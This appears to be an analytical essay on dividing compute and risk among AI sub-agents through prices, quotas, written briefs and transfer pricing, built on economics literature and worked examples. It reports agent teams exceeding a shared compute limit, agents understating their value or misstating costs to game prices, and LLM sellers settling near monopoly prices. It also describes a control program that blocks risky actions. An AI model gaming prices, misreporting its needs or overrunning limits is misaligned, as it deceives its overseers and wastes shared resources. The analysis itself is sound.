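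*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a token budget among questions instead of phases. The value curves are not concave, because a model gains almost nothing from a few tokens of reasoning on a hard problem, then improves quickly once it has enough to finish, and eventually gains little or gets worse. A small model, trained on the lengths of the main model's solutions to other problems, reads each question and predicts the threshold at which reasoning starts to help. The rest of the curve has the same shape for every question. A central search then finds one price for all the questions and sets a token limit for each. A question gets no tokens if its predicted benefit is less than the cost of its tokens at that price.

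Giving up on some questions can greatly increase the number solved. Suppose the budget averages 256 tokens per question, and half the questions need 400 tokens while the other half need 1,000. An equal split solves none of them. Giving 400 tokens to each easier question and none to the harder ones solves half the questions and uses an average of only 200 tokens per question.

On a mixed set of 500 mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same effect. The average budget is in tokens per question.

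| Average budget | Equal split | Shadow price | Shortest predicted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

The last column shows a method that uses the same predictions but accepts the questions with the lowest thresholds until the budget runs out. It does almost as well, so most of the gain comes from knowing which questions to skip rather than from the exact price. With perfect knowledge of the solution lengths, accuracy at the tightest budget would have been 19.0%, so better predictions could still raise accuracy somewhat.

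Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure the value curves instead of assuming their shape. A model answers each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and the majority answer is used. The researchers collected 48 answers per question to estimate accuracy at each level, then searched for the price that would meet an average budget. Doing this for every new question would take too much compute, so they trained a classifier to predict the right level from simple features such as the question's length.

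With an average budget of three answers per question, DeepSeek-V3 reached 57.5% accuracy on a set of competition problems. Assigning levels at random gave 53.4% and used slightly more answers. Most of the extra answers went to medium-difficulty questions, since more attempts rarely help with very easy or nearly impossible ones. When there are hundreds of questions, one price can come very close to the optimum. The paper claims that the price finds the exact optimum, but this isn't true in general for a fixed set of levels.

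In these systems, the price makes the calculation easier but doesn't use the agents' private knowledge. Sending the price to the agents would be more useful when an agent can estimate its own needs better than a central system can, for example after it has started work and found an unexpected problem. But the agents would have to act on the price, and most of Heng's teams exceeded a shared limit even when they could see the running total, so a price may not be enough without a hard limit.

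### Pricing risk as well as compute

Agents that can create further agents share more than compute. Each one with permission to deploy code or use secret data adds to the chance of serious harm. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, gives the whole tree of agents one budget for this risk and another for compute, and proves that a pair of prices can guide each agent's choices. An agent should choose the option with the highest total of:

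- the usefulness of its own work
- minus the risk price times the risk it adds
- minus the compute price times the compute it uses
- plus the expected value of the agents it creates, after their own charges

The agent can do this without knowing what the rest of the tree is doing, because the prices and expected values give it the information it needs. If each additional sub-agent brings less value per unit of risk than the one before, the agent should keep creating them until the next one's value per unit of risk is below the risk price. Suppose each sub-agent adds 0.01 to the risk charge, and successive sub-agents add 5, 3 and 1.5 in value after compute charges. Their values per unit of risk are 500, 300 and 150, so at a risk price of 200 the agent should create two.

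Unlike the token-budget systems, this model has agents respond to prices. A central calculation sets those prices using the usefulness, compute use and risk of every option, and the number of further agents it is likely to create. The theorem assumes that these numbers are known, that there are finitely many types of agent and option, and that the tree does not, on average, grow without limit. Wang's simulations use synthetic data to study other parts of the theory, so they don't test whether real agents would follow such prices or how accurately anyone could estimate the numbers used to set them.

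The prices also keep risk within the budget only on average across many runs, so a single run could still exceed it. Wang therefore adds a separate control program that deducts each risky action from the run's remaining allowance and refuses any action that would exceed it.

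## Where prices fail and instructions are needed

A price of 6 produced the best split in the compute example because each extra unit was worth less to an agent than the one before, so each agent had exactly one best amount at that price. If every unit is worth the same, or if a task needs a whole block of units at once, even the right price may not produce the right split.

### Ties and lumps

Suppose each unit of compute is worth 5 to the first agent and 4 to the second. Each agent can use up to 8 units, and 12 are available. The best split gives 8 units to the first agent and 4 to the second, for a G of 40 + 16 = 56. The shadow price is 4, because an extra unit would go to the second agent and add 4 to G.

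| Price | First agent's request | Second agent's request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | Anything from 0 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
| 4.01 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

At a price of 4, the second agent pays what each unit is worth to it, so its net gain is zero whether it takes 0, 4 or 8 units. If it takes none, G is 40. If it asks for 8, total requests exceed the limit by 4. The price is correct, and the upper bound on G at this price is exactly 56, but the agent has no reason to choose the 4 units the organisation wants it to take. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem in their token budgets by using a model in which each question's allocation falls strictly as the price rises, so only one price uses up the budget.

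All-or-nothing tasks are harder to coordinate with prices. Suppose two tasks each need 7 of the 12 units, and each is worth 10 if it runs and nothing otherwise. Only one fits, so the best G is 10. A task is worth running at any price below 10/7, or about 1.43 per unit, but not above it. Since the tasks are identical, both agents want to run theirs or neither does, so no common price selects exactly one.

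The upper bound on G is 2(10 − 7λ) + 12λ for a price λ up to 10/7, and 12λ above that. It is lowest at λ = 10/7, where it is about 17.1. The difference between this minimum and the achievable 10 is called the duality gap. It arises because the bound is calculated as if 12 units were enough for 12/7 tasks, with an agent able to run five sevenths of a task for five sevenths of its value.

If the second task were worth 9 instead of 10, a price of 1.35 would admit only the first. But 5 units of compute would then be idle, and the usual price adjustment would lower the price until both agents asked for compute again, unless the centre knew to stop.

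The gap matters less when there are many small tasks. If 100 of these tasks share 600 units, 85 fit and are worth 850, while the bound is 857, so a single price can work well for hundreds of questions. The gap matters more for a team with a few large jobs, which is closer to the case with two tasks.

### What headquarters has to add

Baumol and Fabian found, in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, that prices alone often cannot guide a company's divisions. This result comes from a linear model, in which an activity that is profitable at the given prices is profitable at any scale. A division therefore expands a profitable activity until it reaches one of its own limits, and doesn't start an unprofitable one. The company's best plan often requires a level in between, because the divisions also share limits.

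A 1973 reply, *A Note on the Possibility of Decentralization in a Model of Allocation*, disputes the claim that the company's optimum is not in general an optimum for its divisions. The tie example suggests that both sides are partly right. At a price of 4, every amount from 0 to 8 is equally good for the second agent, so the organisation's optimum of 4 units is one of the agent's best choices but not the only one.

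Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure gets around this because the centre dictates the final mix of plans. Dirickx and Jennergren (1979), in *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods*, work through a transport problem that limits the use of certain routes to 9 units. One plan costs 57 but uses 10 units of the limited capacity, and another costs 87 and uses none. At the final price of 3 per unit of capacity, both plans cost 87 in total, so a planner who saw only prices could pick either. The centre combines nine tenths of the first plan with one tenth of the second, which uses exactly 9 units and costs 60 before the capacity charge. This method resolves ties between plans, but it doesn't work for indivisible tasks because they can't be split into fractions.

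Other economists looked for a smaller addition to prices that would still let divisions make their own decisions. In *Effective Control Through Coherent Decentralization with Preemptive Goals*, Charnes, Kortanek and Clower (1967) had headquarters send goals that take precedence over profit. In the tie example, the goal would be "use 4 units". The second agent loses nothing by meeting this goal, because it is indifferent at a price of 4. Charnes and colleagues also showed that the company loses little if the goals are nearly met. In the tie example, an agent that used 3.9 units would lower G by only 0.4.

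Jennergren considered prices that depend on the amount bought in *Decentralization on the Basis of Price Schedules in Linear Decomposable Resource-Allocation Problems* (1972). If the price in the tie example starts at 3 and rises by a quarter with each unit an agent takes, the first agent stops at 8 units, where the price reaches 5, and the second stops at 4, where it reaches 4. But the schedule's designer must know roughly where the agents should stop, and the same schedule can't assign different amounts to two identical tasks.

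Kydland's *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* (1975) adds a priority ordering to the prices and gives a test for whether this is enough in a particular problem. Such an ordering would settle both examples above. In the example with ties, the first agent takes its 8 units and the second uses the remaining 4. In the one with lumps, one agent starts its task and too few units remain for the other. *Decentralization for Multidivision Enterprises* (van de Panne, 1991) lets some divisions set prices while the rest choose quantities. In the example with ties, the second agent could set the price at 4, let the first buy 8 units and keep the rest.

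Prices can still be useful for planning. In *The Efficiency of the Price, Budget, and Mixed Approaches* (1980), Burton and Obel simulated the first five rounds of planning in a model based on a Danish slaughterhouse. Plans that used transfer prices came closer to the optimum in the first few rounds than plans that combined prices and budgets, and budgets alone did worst.

### When to set a quota and when to set a price

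If a lead agent knew all the values and costs, it could get the same result by setting either an amount or a price, except when an agent is indifferent between several amounts at that price or the work comes in indivisible units. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares the two methods when a central planner must set the price or the amount before it knows what the work will cost.

In the basic model, an agent produces some quantity of work, which has a cost and brings the organisation a benefit. The centre can order the quantity that is best on average. Or it can offer a price per unit and let the agent, which will find out its true costs, decide how much to produce. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

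Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, meaning the average squared error in the centre's estimate of what one more unit costs.
- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as output grows.
- B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. It is negative when each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before.

A price is better when Δ is positive, and a quantity is better when Δ is negative. The formula is exact for quadratic cost and benefit curves and approximate otherwise.

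Let C″ be 1, B″ be −3 and σ² be 4. Then Δ = 4 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −4, so a quota is better than a price. Suppose that each unit costs 2 more than the centre expected. The ideal response is to produce only half a unit less, since the benefit falls quickly when output is short. A quota keeps output unchanged, which leaves G 0.5 below its best value, while a price leads the agent to cut output by 2 units, which leaves G 4.5 below. If B″ were −0.5, Δ would be +1 and the price would be better.

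The formula also covers ties, which arise when C″ is close to zero. The agent's marginal cost is then nearly constant, so a tiny error in the price changes its output enormously, and Δ becomes very negative unless the benefit is also nearly linear. Weitzman concluded that prices can be disastrous far more often than quantities can, so a cautious planner will often prefer quantities.

Uncertainty about the benefit does not appear in the formula because the agent does not respond to it under either a quota or a price. This uncertainty does matter if costs and benefits rise and fall together. Suppose a bug turns out to be both harder to fix and more serious than the lead agent thought. A sub-agent working at a fixed price would put in less effort when the organisation wanted more, which strengthens the case for a quota.

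Having many agents can reverse the result. Suppose n agents divide the work equally, and let ρ be the correlation between the centre's errors about their costs. With the numbers above,

Δ = 2 − 6(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the centre's errors about ten agents' costs are unrelated, Δ is +1.4. Agents with unexpectedly high costs do less and those with unexpectedly low costs do more, so the total stays fairly steady and the work moves to where it costs least. But if the centre is wrong about all the agents in the same way, Δ stays at −4 for any number of agents. In this example, a correlation above one third between the errors favours quotas however many agents there are. Sub-agents that run on one model and do similar tasks probably have highly correlated costs, so a large team is not in itself a reason to use prices.

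Whether a lead agent should allocate shared compute by price or by quota depends on what happens when demand exceeds supply. Suppose the lead has set either quotas of 7 and 5 units for two agents or the matching price of 6 per unit, and the first agent's work then turns out to be worth 22x − x² instead of 20x − x². With quotas, G is 160. At a price of 6, the first agent wants 8 units and the total rises to 13. If the organisation can rent the extra unit for 6, G after rent is 161, so the price is slightly better. If a thirteenth unit would crash the machine both agents use, the lead should set quotas.

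Quotas also suit work that other agents are waiting for. Weitzman gives the example of ball bearings inside a large manufacturer. If too few are made, the machines and materials that depend on them stand idle, and if too many are made, the surplus goes into storage. The same applies to a sub-agent that prepares test data for five others. A quota can also be easier to enforce, because the lead agent only has to check whether the sub-agent met it, whereas with a price the lead must measure how much the sub-agent used or produced.

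The choice matters most when a sub-agent works alone until it finishes, and less when the lead can revise its instructions as costs become known.

A lead could also give sub-agents quotas and let them trade. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that trading is never the best option when the regulated goods have independent benefits or complement each other. Two agents searching for the same kind of bug could reasonably trade compute quotas, but an agent checking security should not be able to give its quota to one checking style, because more style checks don't make up for a missed security hole.

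### One round of messages

Price adjustment normally takes several rounds, and Dirickx and Jennergren thought a real company would probably accept three or four at most. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, asked how much a team can achieve in one round.

Their team has a resource manager, who knows the total supply, and several enterprise managers, who each know how productive their own enterprise is. Each enterprise manager makes a local decision, such as which production technique to use, and the resource manager divides the supply. Output is quadratic in these decisions. All the managers want to maximise total output, and Groves and Radner suggest thinking of them as computers that an engineer has to program. They compared four arrangements:

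1. The managers do not communicate.
2. The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise manager replies with the amount it would demand at that price.
3. The resource manager announces the supply, and each enterprise manager replies with everything it knows.
4. Every manager knows everything.

One exchange of prices and demands is exactly as good as full reports to the resource manager, because each enterprise's demand combines what the resource manager needs to know about that enterprise into a single number. The exchange is worse than complete communication only because the enterprise managers do not learn about each other before making their local decisions.

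This shortfall has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of enterprises, so it becomes insignificant in a large team. The table gives the gain over no communication in a simple case of the model, where every productivity term has variance 1, the variance of supply is 1 per enterprise, and the interaction between the resource and the local decision is 0.5.

| Enterprises | Gain from one exchange | Gain from complete communication | Share achieved |
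|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 88% |
| 10 | 14.77 | 15.25 | 97% |
| 100 | 164.70 | 165.25 | 99.7% |

This result strongly favours short messages, but the managers should not act like firms in a market, because their best decisions do not maximise profit at any price common to all enterprises. A manager with an unusually high demand should expect to receive only part of it and choose its production technique accordingly, whereas a profit-maximising manager would plan as though it would get the full amount. The managers therefore need decision rules as well as a price, and someone has to give them those rules in advance.

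In another team problem, from Arrow, the centre's best message is a limit on how much each manager delivers. Each manager holds a different resource, and making one unit of a product worth 1 takes one unit of every resource. Managers know only their own supply and can put leftover units to a less valuable use. Arrow proved that they should all deliver what they have up to the same limit, which the centre calculates from the supply probabilities and sends as an instruction.

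Suppose there are two resources, each supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and a leftover unit is worth 0.2. The best ceiling on each manager's delivery is 6, because the other manager would too often be unable to match a larger one. The expected value is 3.44, compared with 3.33 if both deliver everything and 4.00 if each knows the other's supply. A fixed price per unit could not make the managers stop at 6, because they would deliver everything if the price were above 0.2 and nothing if it were below.

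### What a written brief can carry

Weitzman compared single prices with single quantities because anything more elaborate seemed impractical. The ideal message would list what to do in every circumstance, but it would take a lot of work to write and be hard to understand. Language models make such detailed messages more practical, since a lead agent can write a page of conditions in seconds and a sub-agent can read it as quickly. The conditions still have to refer to things the sub-agent can observe.

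A brief can give one agent the exclusive right to do something. If two agents try to edit the same file, a common price would let in both or neither, as with the two tasks of 7 units. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that gave vague instructions about a chip shortage. One sub-agent researched the 2021 shortage, while two others ran nearly identical searches on 2025 supply chains. Raising the price of searching would have discouraged all three, including the one doing useful work. The solution was to give each sub-agent a specific objective and clear boundaries.

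*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns physics results into computer-checkable proofs. Its lead agent gives parallel sub-agents separate sets of files to edit. The lead can also order the work so that a scouting agent first finds existing lemmas that might be useful and leaves a memo, which the lead passes to the agent that writes the proof. Neither agent could infer from a price for compute that the scouting had to come first.

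The same system gives sub-agents lists of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. One entry can save an agent from spending hours on an impossible proof. A higher price for compute might make the agent give up sooner, but it would do the same to an agent whose proof was nearly finished.

Explaining the reasons for a task helps when a sub-agent runs into something the lead did not foresee. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the brief is the only context a sub-agent receives. *SearchSwarm* found that bare instructions led to aimless searches and to sub-agents checking facts that the lead had already confirmed. The lead must now explain why the subtask matters, what it has established, what is still uncertain and which approaches it has ruled out. An agent that knows why someone wants a figure can decide whether an estimate will do when the exact figure isn't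 available. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, likewise instructs lead agents to state the rationale, the limits of the task and how they will judge the result.

A brief may still omit a requirement, and a sub-agent may fail to follow its brief. The proof-writing system, for instance, uses separate file sets by convention, but the software does not enforce the separation.

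## Charging one agent for another's work

In many teams, agents call one another as well as receiving briefs from a lead agent. A coding agent might ask a research agent how a software library behaves, then send its finished change to a review agent. If the coding agent's local objective rewards only good code, it leaves out the cost of these calls. A transfer price, which the calling agent pays for the other's work, can add that cost to its objective. The payment cancels out within the organisation, as Baldenius (2009) notes in *Internal Pricing*, so it affects G only by changing what the agents decide to do.

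### Hirshleifer's rule

In 1955 Paul Cook asked whether a firm's divisions might reduce the profit of the whole firm by pursuing their own profits. According to *The Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Eden, 2018), he wanted to know whether divisions should trade with outsiders, and whether they should charge each other their costs or the market price. *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) gives the standard answer. If a competitive outside market exists, the transfer price, which one division charges another, should be the market price. Otherwise it should be the supplier's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, at the output that is best for the firm.

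Suppose that q answers from a research agent add 30q − q² to the value of a coding agent's work and cost q²/2 to produce. G is the value minus the cost. With no outside market, the rule follows in four steps:

1. One more answer adds value at a rate of 30 − 2q and cost at a rate of q. These are equal at q = 10, where G reaches its maximum of 150.
2. At a price t that it can't influence, the coding agent buys answers until 30 − 2q = t.
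3. At the same price, the research agent supplies answers until its marginal cost, q, equals t.
4. Both agents therefore choose 10 answers when t = 10, which is the marginal cost at the best output.

Now suppose outsiders buy and sell identical answers at 12. At a transfer price of 12, the research agent produces 12 answers, the coding agent uses 9 and the organisation sells the other 3. G rises to 153. At the old price of 10, the coding agent would have used a tenth answer that was worth 11 to it, even though an outsider would have paid 12.

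The market price, where one exists, is not always the right charge. Cook pointed out that a supplier with spare capacity should charge marginal cost. J. R. Gould considered firms that pay more when they buy outside than they receive when they sell. If the organisation could buy answers at 12 but sell them at only 8, it would do best to trade internally at 10 rather than use the market.

Hirshleifer's rule also assumes that the divisions are independent in two ways. One division's costs must not depend on how much the other does, apart from what it pays for the transferred product, and sales of one product must not affect demand for the other. Spillovers onto other agents cause a similar problem. If each answer also created checking work that cost a third agent 3, the best number of answers would be 9. The coding agent should then pay 12 per answer and the research agent should receive 9,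 so no single price would work. Eden observes that interdependence is normal in multinational firms, which makes market prices a second-best solution.

### Prices that are too high or too low

Here is how the two agents fare under four ways of setting the price, when neither can trade outside.

| Method | Price | Answers | Research agent's profit | Coding agent's profit | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
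| Free service | 0 | 15 | −112.5 | 225 | 112.5 |
| Average cost | 6 | 12 | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Marginal cost at the best output | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Supplier sets the price | 18 | 6 | 90 | 36 | 126 |

If the research agent can set its own price, it must charge 30 − 2q to sell q answers. Its profit, (30 − 2q)q − q²/2, is highest at 6 answers and a price of 18. One more answer would then cost only about 6 to produce, so the organisation goes without answers that are worth more than they cost. Economists call this double marginalisation, because the supplier adds a margin to its cost and the buyer adds another when it sells the final product.

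Charging the average cost instead leads the coding agent to request too many answers. Twelve answers cost 72 in total, or 6 each, and at a price of 6 the coding agent requests twelve. But the twelfth adds only 7 to the value of the coding agent's work and 11.5 to the research agent's costs. If answers are free, the coding agent requests even more, and the last five together add 25 in value and 62.5 in cost.

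### Does the rule defeat delegation?

Enzer (1975), in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing*, objected that a buyer can manipulate a price based on marginal cost. Suppose the coding agent knows that the price will equal the research agent's marginal cost for the quantity it orders. It can then lower the price of every answer by ordering fewer. It does best by ordering 7.5 answers on average at a price of 7.5, which raises its profit from 100 to 112.5 and lowers G to about 140.6. Headquarters could prevent this by telling the coding agent to order 10, but it would then be making the decision it meant to delegate.

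Enzer's solution was to charge a form of average cost, but the result differs from the table's because the buyer knows that its order will change the average. In the table, the coding agent treats the price of 6 as fixed. Under Enzer's scheme, it in effect pays the research agent's whole cost, q²/2. Its profit is then 30q − q² − q²/2, which is G, and it orders 10 answers. Headquarters can add a fixed charge to divide the profit differently. With a charge of 50, the coding agent earns 100 and the research agent earns 50, as they do under Hirshleifer's rule.

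Enzer's scheme works only if the buyer knows the supplier's costs at every quantity. A buyer that takes the price as fixed needs much less information. If many agents use the same service, each has little influence on the price anyway.

Baldenius points out that headquarters usually can't determine the marginal cost of an individual product, which limits the practical use of Hirshleifer's result. In the example, headquarters would need both formulas to calculate the price of 10, and if it had them, it could simply order ten answers. The agents could instead find the price through rounds of offers and replies, as in dual decomposition. Most firms choose a general pricing method and leave the numbers to their divisions.

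### Who pays for improvements

Marginal-cost pricing can also discourage a supplier from becoming more efficient. Suppose the research agent could build a reusable index that halves its costs, from q²/2 to q²/4. The best number of answers would rise to 12, and G would rise from 150 to 180 before subtracting the cost of the index, so the index is worth building if it costs less than 30. Whether the research agent gains from building it depends on how the organisation sets the price.

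| Method | Research agent's profit without the index | With the index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 50 | 36 | −14 |
| Negotiation with an equal split | 75 | 90 | +15 |
| Supplier sets the price | 90 | 100 | +10 |

Under marginal-cost pricing, the price falls from 10 to 6 and the research agent would be worse off even if the index were free. Under negotiation, the two agents agree on the quantity with the highest joint profit and divide the gain, so the research agent builds the index only if it costs less than 15. If the index costs 20, the agent won't build it, and the organisation misses a net gain of 10. This is the hold-up problem, in which one side pays the full cost of an investment but must share the benefits in later bargaining.

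*Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, 1999) compares negotiation with a common alternative, in which the supplier reports a cost per unit and the buyer decides how much to order at that price. In the main model nobody can check the report, so the supplier in effect sets its own price. Negotiation often does better despite hold-up, because the supplier's inflated price leads the buyer to order less, and a supplier that sells less also gains less from cutting its costs.

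They also found cases that favour prices based on reported costs. In one, the buyer's demand hardly falls until the price reaches some ceiling. For example, a coding agent might need exactly one review for each change and be willing to pay up to 20 for it. A price of 20 would then move profit to the reviewer without reducing the number of reviews. Reported costs can also work better if only the buyer invests and the supplier can't exaggerate its costs much, since the buyer then keeps most of the benefit.

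These comparisons assume that each side knows the other's costs and values. When the two sides don't, they sometimes miss deals that would have benefited both. Baldenius finds that negotiation often still produces more total gain. He recommends giving more bargaining power to the side with more private information and better opportunities to invest.

If headquarters does know the supplier's costs, it can add a markup so that the supplier gains from selling more. Baldenius explains that the markup should be a fixed amount per unit. A percentage of actual cost would reward waste. At a 20% markup, a research agent that used 20,000 tokens on an answer would earn twice as much as one that used 10,000.

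### Outside customers and reserved capacity

In *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms*, Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) studied whether a supplier that has no competitors and sells the same product inside and outside its firm should give internal buyers a discount. They found that a suitable discount always raises the firm's profit if the supplier is short of capacity.

Suppose a research agent can produce only 12 answers, at negligible running cost. The coding agent values them as before, and outsiders will buy 24 − p answers at a price of p. If both pay the same price, it settles at 18 and each takes 6. An extra answer is then worth about 18 to the coding agent, but selling it outside would bring in only about 12, because the research agent would have to lower its price on the other outside sales too. If the coding agent gets a discount of about 23% on the outside price,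 the outside price rises to 19.5 and the internal price falls to 15. The coding agent takes 7.5 answers, outsiders take 4.5, and the organisation's total rises from 252 to 256.5.

When the supplier has plenty of capacity, an internal discount can leave the organisation worse off. The supplier may raise its outside price to make up for the discount, and the loss of outside sales may exceed the gain from internal ones.

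Capacity also complicates full-cost pricing, which charges for equipment as well as running costs. Suppose a machine costs 100 a month to reserve and each job costs 2 to run. With 20 jobs a month, the full cost is 7 per job. An agent charged 7 would refuse a job worth 5, even though the machine is already paid for and the job would add only 2 to the organisation's costs. Charging only for jobs that run also lets an agent reserve far more capacity than it needs, because it pays nothing for the part it doesn't use.

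Dutta and Reichelstein (2019) show in *Capacity Rights and Full Cost Transfer Pricing* that a two-part charge can solve both problems. The buyer pays a fixed sum, including interest, for the capacity it reserves, plus the running cost of each job. This can lead to efficient investment and use if each division needs its own equipment. If they can share equipment, they may also need to renegotiate who uses it each month, and the method works in more situations if the division that owns it must approve the other's reservations. Both versions tend to work best when demand is stable and equipment costs are large relative to running costs.

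### Whether to have an internal market at all

Firms often bring work in-house to avoid the incentives that a market creates. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, credit this point to several economists, including Holmström and Tirole (1991), in *Transfer Pricing and Organizational Form*. An independent supplier may spend effort making its product attractive to other buyers just to strengthen its bargaining position, and that effort is wasted if the product never goes to them. An employee who doesn't own the product has no reason to do this. Holmström and Tirole also derived how much a manager's pay should depend on the division's results and how much on the whole firm's, so a firm doesn't have to rely on the transfer price alone.

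Baker and colleagues proved that a firm can't fully reproduce a market's incentives when they depend on qualities that no contract can specify. The firm could promise bonuses for such qualities, but it would sometimes be tempted not to pay. The prospect of losing future cooperation should deter it. But if the arrangement only matches what the market would deliver, the two sides can trade in the market instead, so the firm would lose nothing later by breaking its promise. The proof doesn't rule out promises that do better than the market, because then both sides would lose by separating.

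Much of this may not apply to AI agents. An organisation owns everything its agents produce and can write payments into their software, so an agent has no product to withhold and no need to trust a promise of payment. If two agents in the same organisation have a hold-up problem, it's probably because someone instructed them to bargain for their own profit. Quality is still hard to specify, so an agent paid for each review still has a reason to produce many shallow ones.

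### What firms do

In surveys cited by Baldenius and Reichelstein, between 30% and 45% of firms based internal prices on market prices. In a 1984 Price Waterhouse survey, 17% of firms used the market price itself and 27% used an adjusted one. For services, which are closer to what AI agents provide, cost plus a markup was the most common method in a 2008 Ernst & Young survey of multinationals cited by Baldenius. Bonin (1978), in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment*, noted that Western corporations and planned economies generally did not charge marginal cost and more often charged some form of average cost.

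These figures are weak evidence of which method coordinates work best. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* (2004) reports that most companies used a single set of transfer prices and chose them mainly to reduce taxes. Enzer describes a case without that motive, in which the US Air Force required a test centre to operate like an independent firm and charge close to average cost. The experiment failed, partly because the centre had high fixed costs, and Enzer thought the centre should have started by charging only average variable cost.

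Besides the pricing method, the instructions managers receive can matter. The American Accounting Association summarises an experiment in which 65 MBA students predicted the transfer price that a buyer and a seller would agree on. Buyers' and sellers' predictions differed by about $10.67 on average, but by only $2.53 when the students had seen a company statement about cooperative values. Nearly all the change was in the buyers' predictions. A similar statement in a prompt might make language-model agents bargain less hard, but the experiment didn't test that.

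### What a call between agents costs

The most visible cost of a call is its tokens. Model providers usually charge a constant price per token, so marginal and average cost are often close. They differ when an agent has to read a lot before it can answer anything. Suppose a research agent reads 50,000 tokens of code and then uses 2,000 tokens on each question. This ignores the smaller cost of keeping the code in context. Ten questions take 70,000 tokens, an average of 7,000. Charging 7,000 for each would discourage a question worth 5,000 tokens, even though answering it would add only 2,000. The organisation should charge 2,000 per question and decide separately whether the whole set of questions justifies the initial reading.

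Calls can also make other agents wait. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) includes this delay in an agent's effective price, which is the sum of the money price, the value of time lost to congestion, and any compliance and environmental costs. The delay matters most when a service is near capacity. The table uses a standard queueing model in which changes arrive at random and a reviewer can check an average of ten an hour.

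| Changes arriving per hour | Average time to get a change back | Total delay that one more change causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours |

An agent that sends a change for review accounts only for its own wait. At nine changes an hour, this leaves out nine tenths of the delay it causes. If the reviewer is a person, whose time is hard to increase, that delay could easily cost more than the tokens. A cheap coding agent might therefore be expensive for the organisation if it sends every small edit for human review.

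Companies faced the same problem with shared computers decades ago. Mendelson's *Pricing Computer Services* showed how to set prices and capacity while counting the value of users' time. A later paper, *User Delay Costs and Internal Pricing for a Service Facility*, found that the best prices leave the service with a deficit. In a simple queue with well-chosen capacity, the right price for a job equals the cost of one unit of capacity. But the service also needs spare capacity to keep waiting times down, and the charges don't cover it. If the best capacity for handling eight jobs an hour is ten jobs an hour, the charges cover 80% of the cost. Raising prices to close the gap would discourage jobs that are worth running.

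Charging for calls may not be worthwhile if they are cheap enough. In the running example, free service was worse than letting the supplier set its own price. But if answers cost a tenth as much to produce, free service would come within 0.6 of the best possible G of about 214, while letting the supplier set its price would reduce G to about 163. A badly set price could therefore do much more harm than free service when the calls are quick lookups.

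### Systems in which agents pay each other

There is little evidence on internal billing between AI agents. Researchers have designed several markets for them, but it is hard to find published accounts of an organisation that charges its own working agents for each other's services and measures the effect on its results.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) addresses a problem close to transfer pricing. Agents pass a task along through a series of auctions, and each subtracts the cost of its own model calls from its reward. The agent that completes the task receives the final reward. The design also allows for imperfect competition, since a specialised agent may be the only one able to do its step and could then charge too much, as the research agent did when it charged 18. *IEMAS* (2026) instead matches clients with agents in periodic auctions. Clients bid based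 on the quality and speed they expect, and agents state the prices they want. The system has to rely on estimates because the cost and quality of a language model's work are uncertain beforehand.

In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents negotiate without an auction. Before acting, each agent considers whether its action would help or harm the others. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and propose how to redistribute the total reward. This could correct for spillovers, but it relies on the models' own estimates.

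Language models that set prices don't reliably compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports on markets in which every seller was a language model. In some set-ups, prices were close to the monopoly level. When agents saw summaries of past prices and their rivals' current prices, prices settled at the lower one-shot equilibrium, where no seller could gain by changing only its own price. The sellers were competitors rather than agents of one organisation, but the results suggest that small changes in what agents see can greatly affect the prices they choose.

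An organisation can avoid this risk by charging the caller without paying the supplier. The research agent doesn't need a profit motive if its instructions already require it to answer every call. The software could subtract the marginal cost of each call from the coding agent's score, but this would affect the coding agent's behaviour only if the score is part of its local objective. The software should also measure token use itself, because an agent that reports its own costs may have a reason to misstate them.

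## Whether agents report and act truthfully

A price leads to the best split only if agents respond to it according to what compute is really worth to them. In the running example, the right price of 6 gives the first agent 7 of the 12 units and a score (its value minus its charges) of 49. Suppose this agent, whose true value is 20x − x², reports the second agent's lower formula, 16x − x². The two agents now look identical to the centre, so the price settles at 4 and each gets 6 units.

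| | First agent truthful | First agent understates |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 4 |
| Split | 7 and 5 | 6 and 6 |
| First agent's score | 49 | 60 |
| Second agent's score | 25 | 36 |
| Total charges | 72 | 48 |
| G | 146 | 144 |

The first agent gives up a unit it values at 7 but saves 18 in charges. The second agent also gains from the lower price, so it has no reason to object. The first agent does best by claiming about 10.7x − x², which raises its score to 65.3 and lowers G to 135.1.

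A false price can also mislead the organisation about whether to buy more compute. If an extra unit costs 5, the organisation should buy it, because it would add 5.5 to G. But a false price of 4 makes the unit appear to be worth less than it costs.

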